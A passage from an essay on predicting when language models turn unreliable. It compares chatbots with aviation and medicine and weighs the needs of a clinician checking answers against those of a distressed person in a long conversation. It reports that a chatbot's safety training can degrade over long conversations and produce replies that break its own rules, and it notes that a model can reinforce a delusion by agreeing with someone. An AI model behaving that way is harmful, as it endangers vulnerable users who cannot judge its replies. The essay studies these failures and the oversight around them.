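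A working formula could still change a lawsuit by making precautions cheaper. If a developer could calculate the moment of failure at little cost and didn't build an alarm, an injured user could argue that adding one was the reasonable alternative design. The formula would have to be accurate, though, and Johnson and Huo have hardly measured how far its predicted step is from the actual one.

The worked example in the legal paper also contradicts one of its main warnings. The paper says that novel legal questions, its content type C, destabilize the model, so that the tool fails just when a lawyer most needs it. But the example reuses the vectors of the February 2026 paper, with the version of C that delays the tipping point. The model writes six correct outputs before it fabricates a case when the prompt includes both novel questions, but only two when the lawyer leaves them out. Even so,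 models may well invent more cases on unsettled points of law, where there is less real case law to draw on.

### Aircraft, medicines and experts

People trust many things without knowing when they will fail. Aviation regulators expect an aircraft system to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours. Airliners have at least two engines because any one of them may stop without warning. In the European Union, medicine leaflets list a side effect as common if it affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 patients, but nobody knows in advance which patients will have it. Doctors and lawyers make mistakes at unpredictable times, but they need a license, and the people they serve can get a second opinion or sue if harmed.

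Johnson's own comparison with the jet supports this side of the argument. Engineers know how the aircraft flies, but they can't predict from that which flight a pump will break on. Passengers are safe because engineers measure how often pumps break, inspect them and install spares.

Each of these safeguards works less well for a language model. A fatigue crack grows over many flights, so inspectors can time their inspections to catch it while it is small, but a model can go from a sound sentence to a false one in a single token. Engineers also test parts under the loads they will carry in service, while a model's failure rate on typical prompts may not apply to an unusual prompt or a very long conversation.

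A backup protects people only if it fails independently of the original. If two doctors each misdiagnose 5% of cases and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 0.25% of cases. A language model that is wrong 5% of the time may give two wrong answers in close to 5% of cases, because some errors recur in every sample. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but some checked the chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot.

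Errors can also be correlated across users. Suppose a million people ask for the same medical advice and each has a 1% chance of a wrong answer. If the errors are independent, very close to 10,000 people get bad advice, and a health service can plan for that. If all the errors share one cause, each person's chance of a wrong answer is still 1%, but there is a 99% chance that nobody gets bad advice and a 1% chance that all million do.

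People can trust a technology even when its failures are correlated, as they do in aviation. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 after the same flight-control software pushed their noses down, killing 346 people. Regulators grounded the whole fleet until Boeing had changed the design. They could do this because investigators had recovered the flight recorders and other countries' regulators had the power to act. A developer can correct a chatbot for every user with one update, but someone first has to discover that it is failing, which is much harder if the failures happen in private and the people they harm don't recognize them.

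### A clinician who can verify the answer

Suppose a hospital doctor asks a model for a drug dose and can check the answer in a reference work in two minutes. If she considers the harm from a wrong dose as bad as losing 100 hours of work, checking is worth the time whenever the model is wrong more than once in 3,000 answers. No current model has proven more reliable than that on arbitrary medical questions, so she should check every dose, with or without a forecast of when the model will fail.

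The mammography results give reason to doubt that doctors really check. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* also cites a randomized trial in which physicians relied too much on a language model's diagnoses, even when the model was wrong. A trial in ordinary practice was more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who didn't, and a classifier could hardly distinguish them. The doctors therefore don't seem to have copied the chatbot's assessments, although the comparison doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

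One remedy is to make answers easier to check. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people verified answers faster, and about as accurately, when the software showed them relevant passages from the source document. Explanations written by a language model also saved time, but made people rely on the AI more.

Warnings are useful for a long report, where checking every statement may take too much time. If 20 of 1,000 names and dates are wrong, a doctor who checks only the ones flagged by the best probes from Obeso and colleagues, at a 10% false-alarm rate, would make about 112 checks instead of 1,000 and miss 6 errors. She has to know that those 6 errors are still in the unflagged text.

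A warning can help people decide when to check an answer without identifying the exact word that is wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested different displays of a model's uncertainty. With one score for the whole answer, 51% of people reported searching the web when the answer was wrong and 40% when it was right. With scores for the relations stated in the answer, the figures were 34% and 16%. With scores for single tokens, or with no scores, the study didn't detect more searching when the answer was wrong.

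Many people who ask chatbots medical questions aren't clinicians. George Washington University's *The Hidden Tipping Point Inside AI Medical Advice* (2026) reports that about one in six US adults use chatbots for health information at least once a month. People without clinical training can check an answer with a pharmacist or a reliable website, but they are less likely than clinicians to recognize that it needs checking.

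### A distressed person in a long private conversation

Someone who talks to a chatbot for hours about suicide is in a different position, because they may be unable to judge the replies, nobody else sees them, and one reply can do harm that can't be undone.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model’s safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide, then give an answer that breaks its own rules after many more messages. Because the manufacturer has described this risk publicly, it is hard to call it unforeseeable. The article does not predict at which message the safeguards will fail.

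A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced parental controls and plans to send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models. In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen as likely to cause failures. If that figure is per reply and failures are independent, a conversation with 20 such replies would have only about a 36% chance of containing no failure. If it is per conversation, fewer than 5% of such conversations would contain a failure.

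OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Jones and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 700 million, so this would be over a million people a week. Even a low failure rate could affect many of them.

The most recent figures come from OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026). In tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. The company doesn't give the starting rates, so the 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 64% to 96%. ChatGPT can now also use short notes that a separate model writes about warning signs in earlier conversations.

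All these results come from OpenAI's own tests. Aircraft manufacturers also test their own parts, but a regulator reviews the evidence and investigators examine crashes. The most important safeguard missing for this use is an outside check, such as independent tests on long conversations and a way for researchers to study failures without exposing users' private messages.

A warning to a user in crisis may be useless, because the user may ignore it. The warning has to reach software that can change or block the reply, or another person who can help. Software can check a finished reply before the user sees it, so an alarm raised after the first harmful token can still protect the user. Early warning matters more when the model speaks its reply aloud while generating it, or when an agent carries out each step immediately.

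The table compares what the two people need.

| | Clinician checking an answer | Distressed person in a long conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | Shows whether a check is worth the time | Helps developers and regulators if they measure it in long conversations |
| Warning | Directs checks within a long report | Has to trigger action by software or another person |
| Abstention | Costs little, because she has other sources | Should withhold dangerous details without ending the conversation |
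| Outside check | A reference work or a colleague | A crisis line, a trusted contact and independent tests of the product |

Forecasting when output will become unreliable would help the distressed person most, because they have the fewest other protections, but the tipping formula is also hardest to apply in their case. The formula needs examples of desirable and undesirable output. Johnson said after his 2025 lecture that these are easy to tell apart for the shape of the Earth or tax rules, but less clear for mental health advice. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A model can also reinforce a delusion by agreeing with the person in many small ways, with no clear point where the conversation went wrong.
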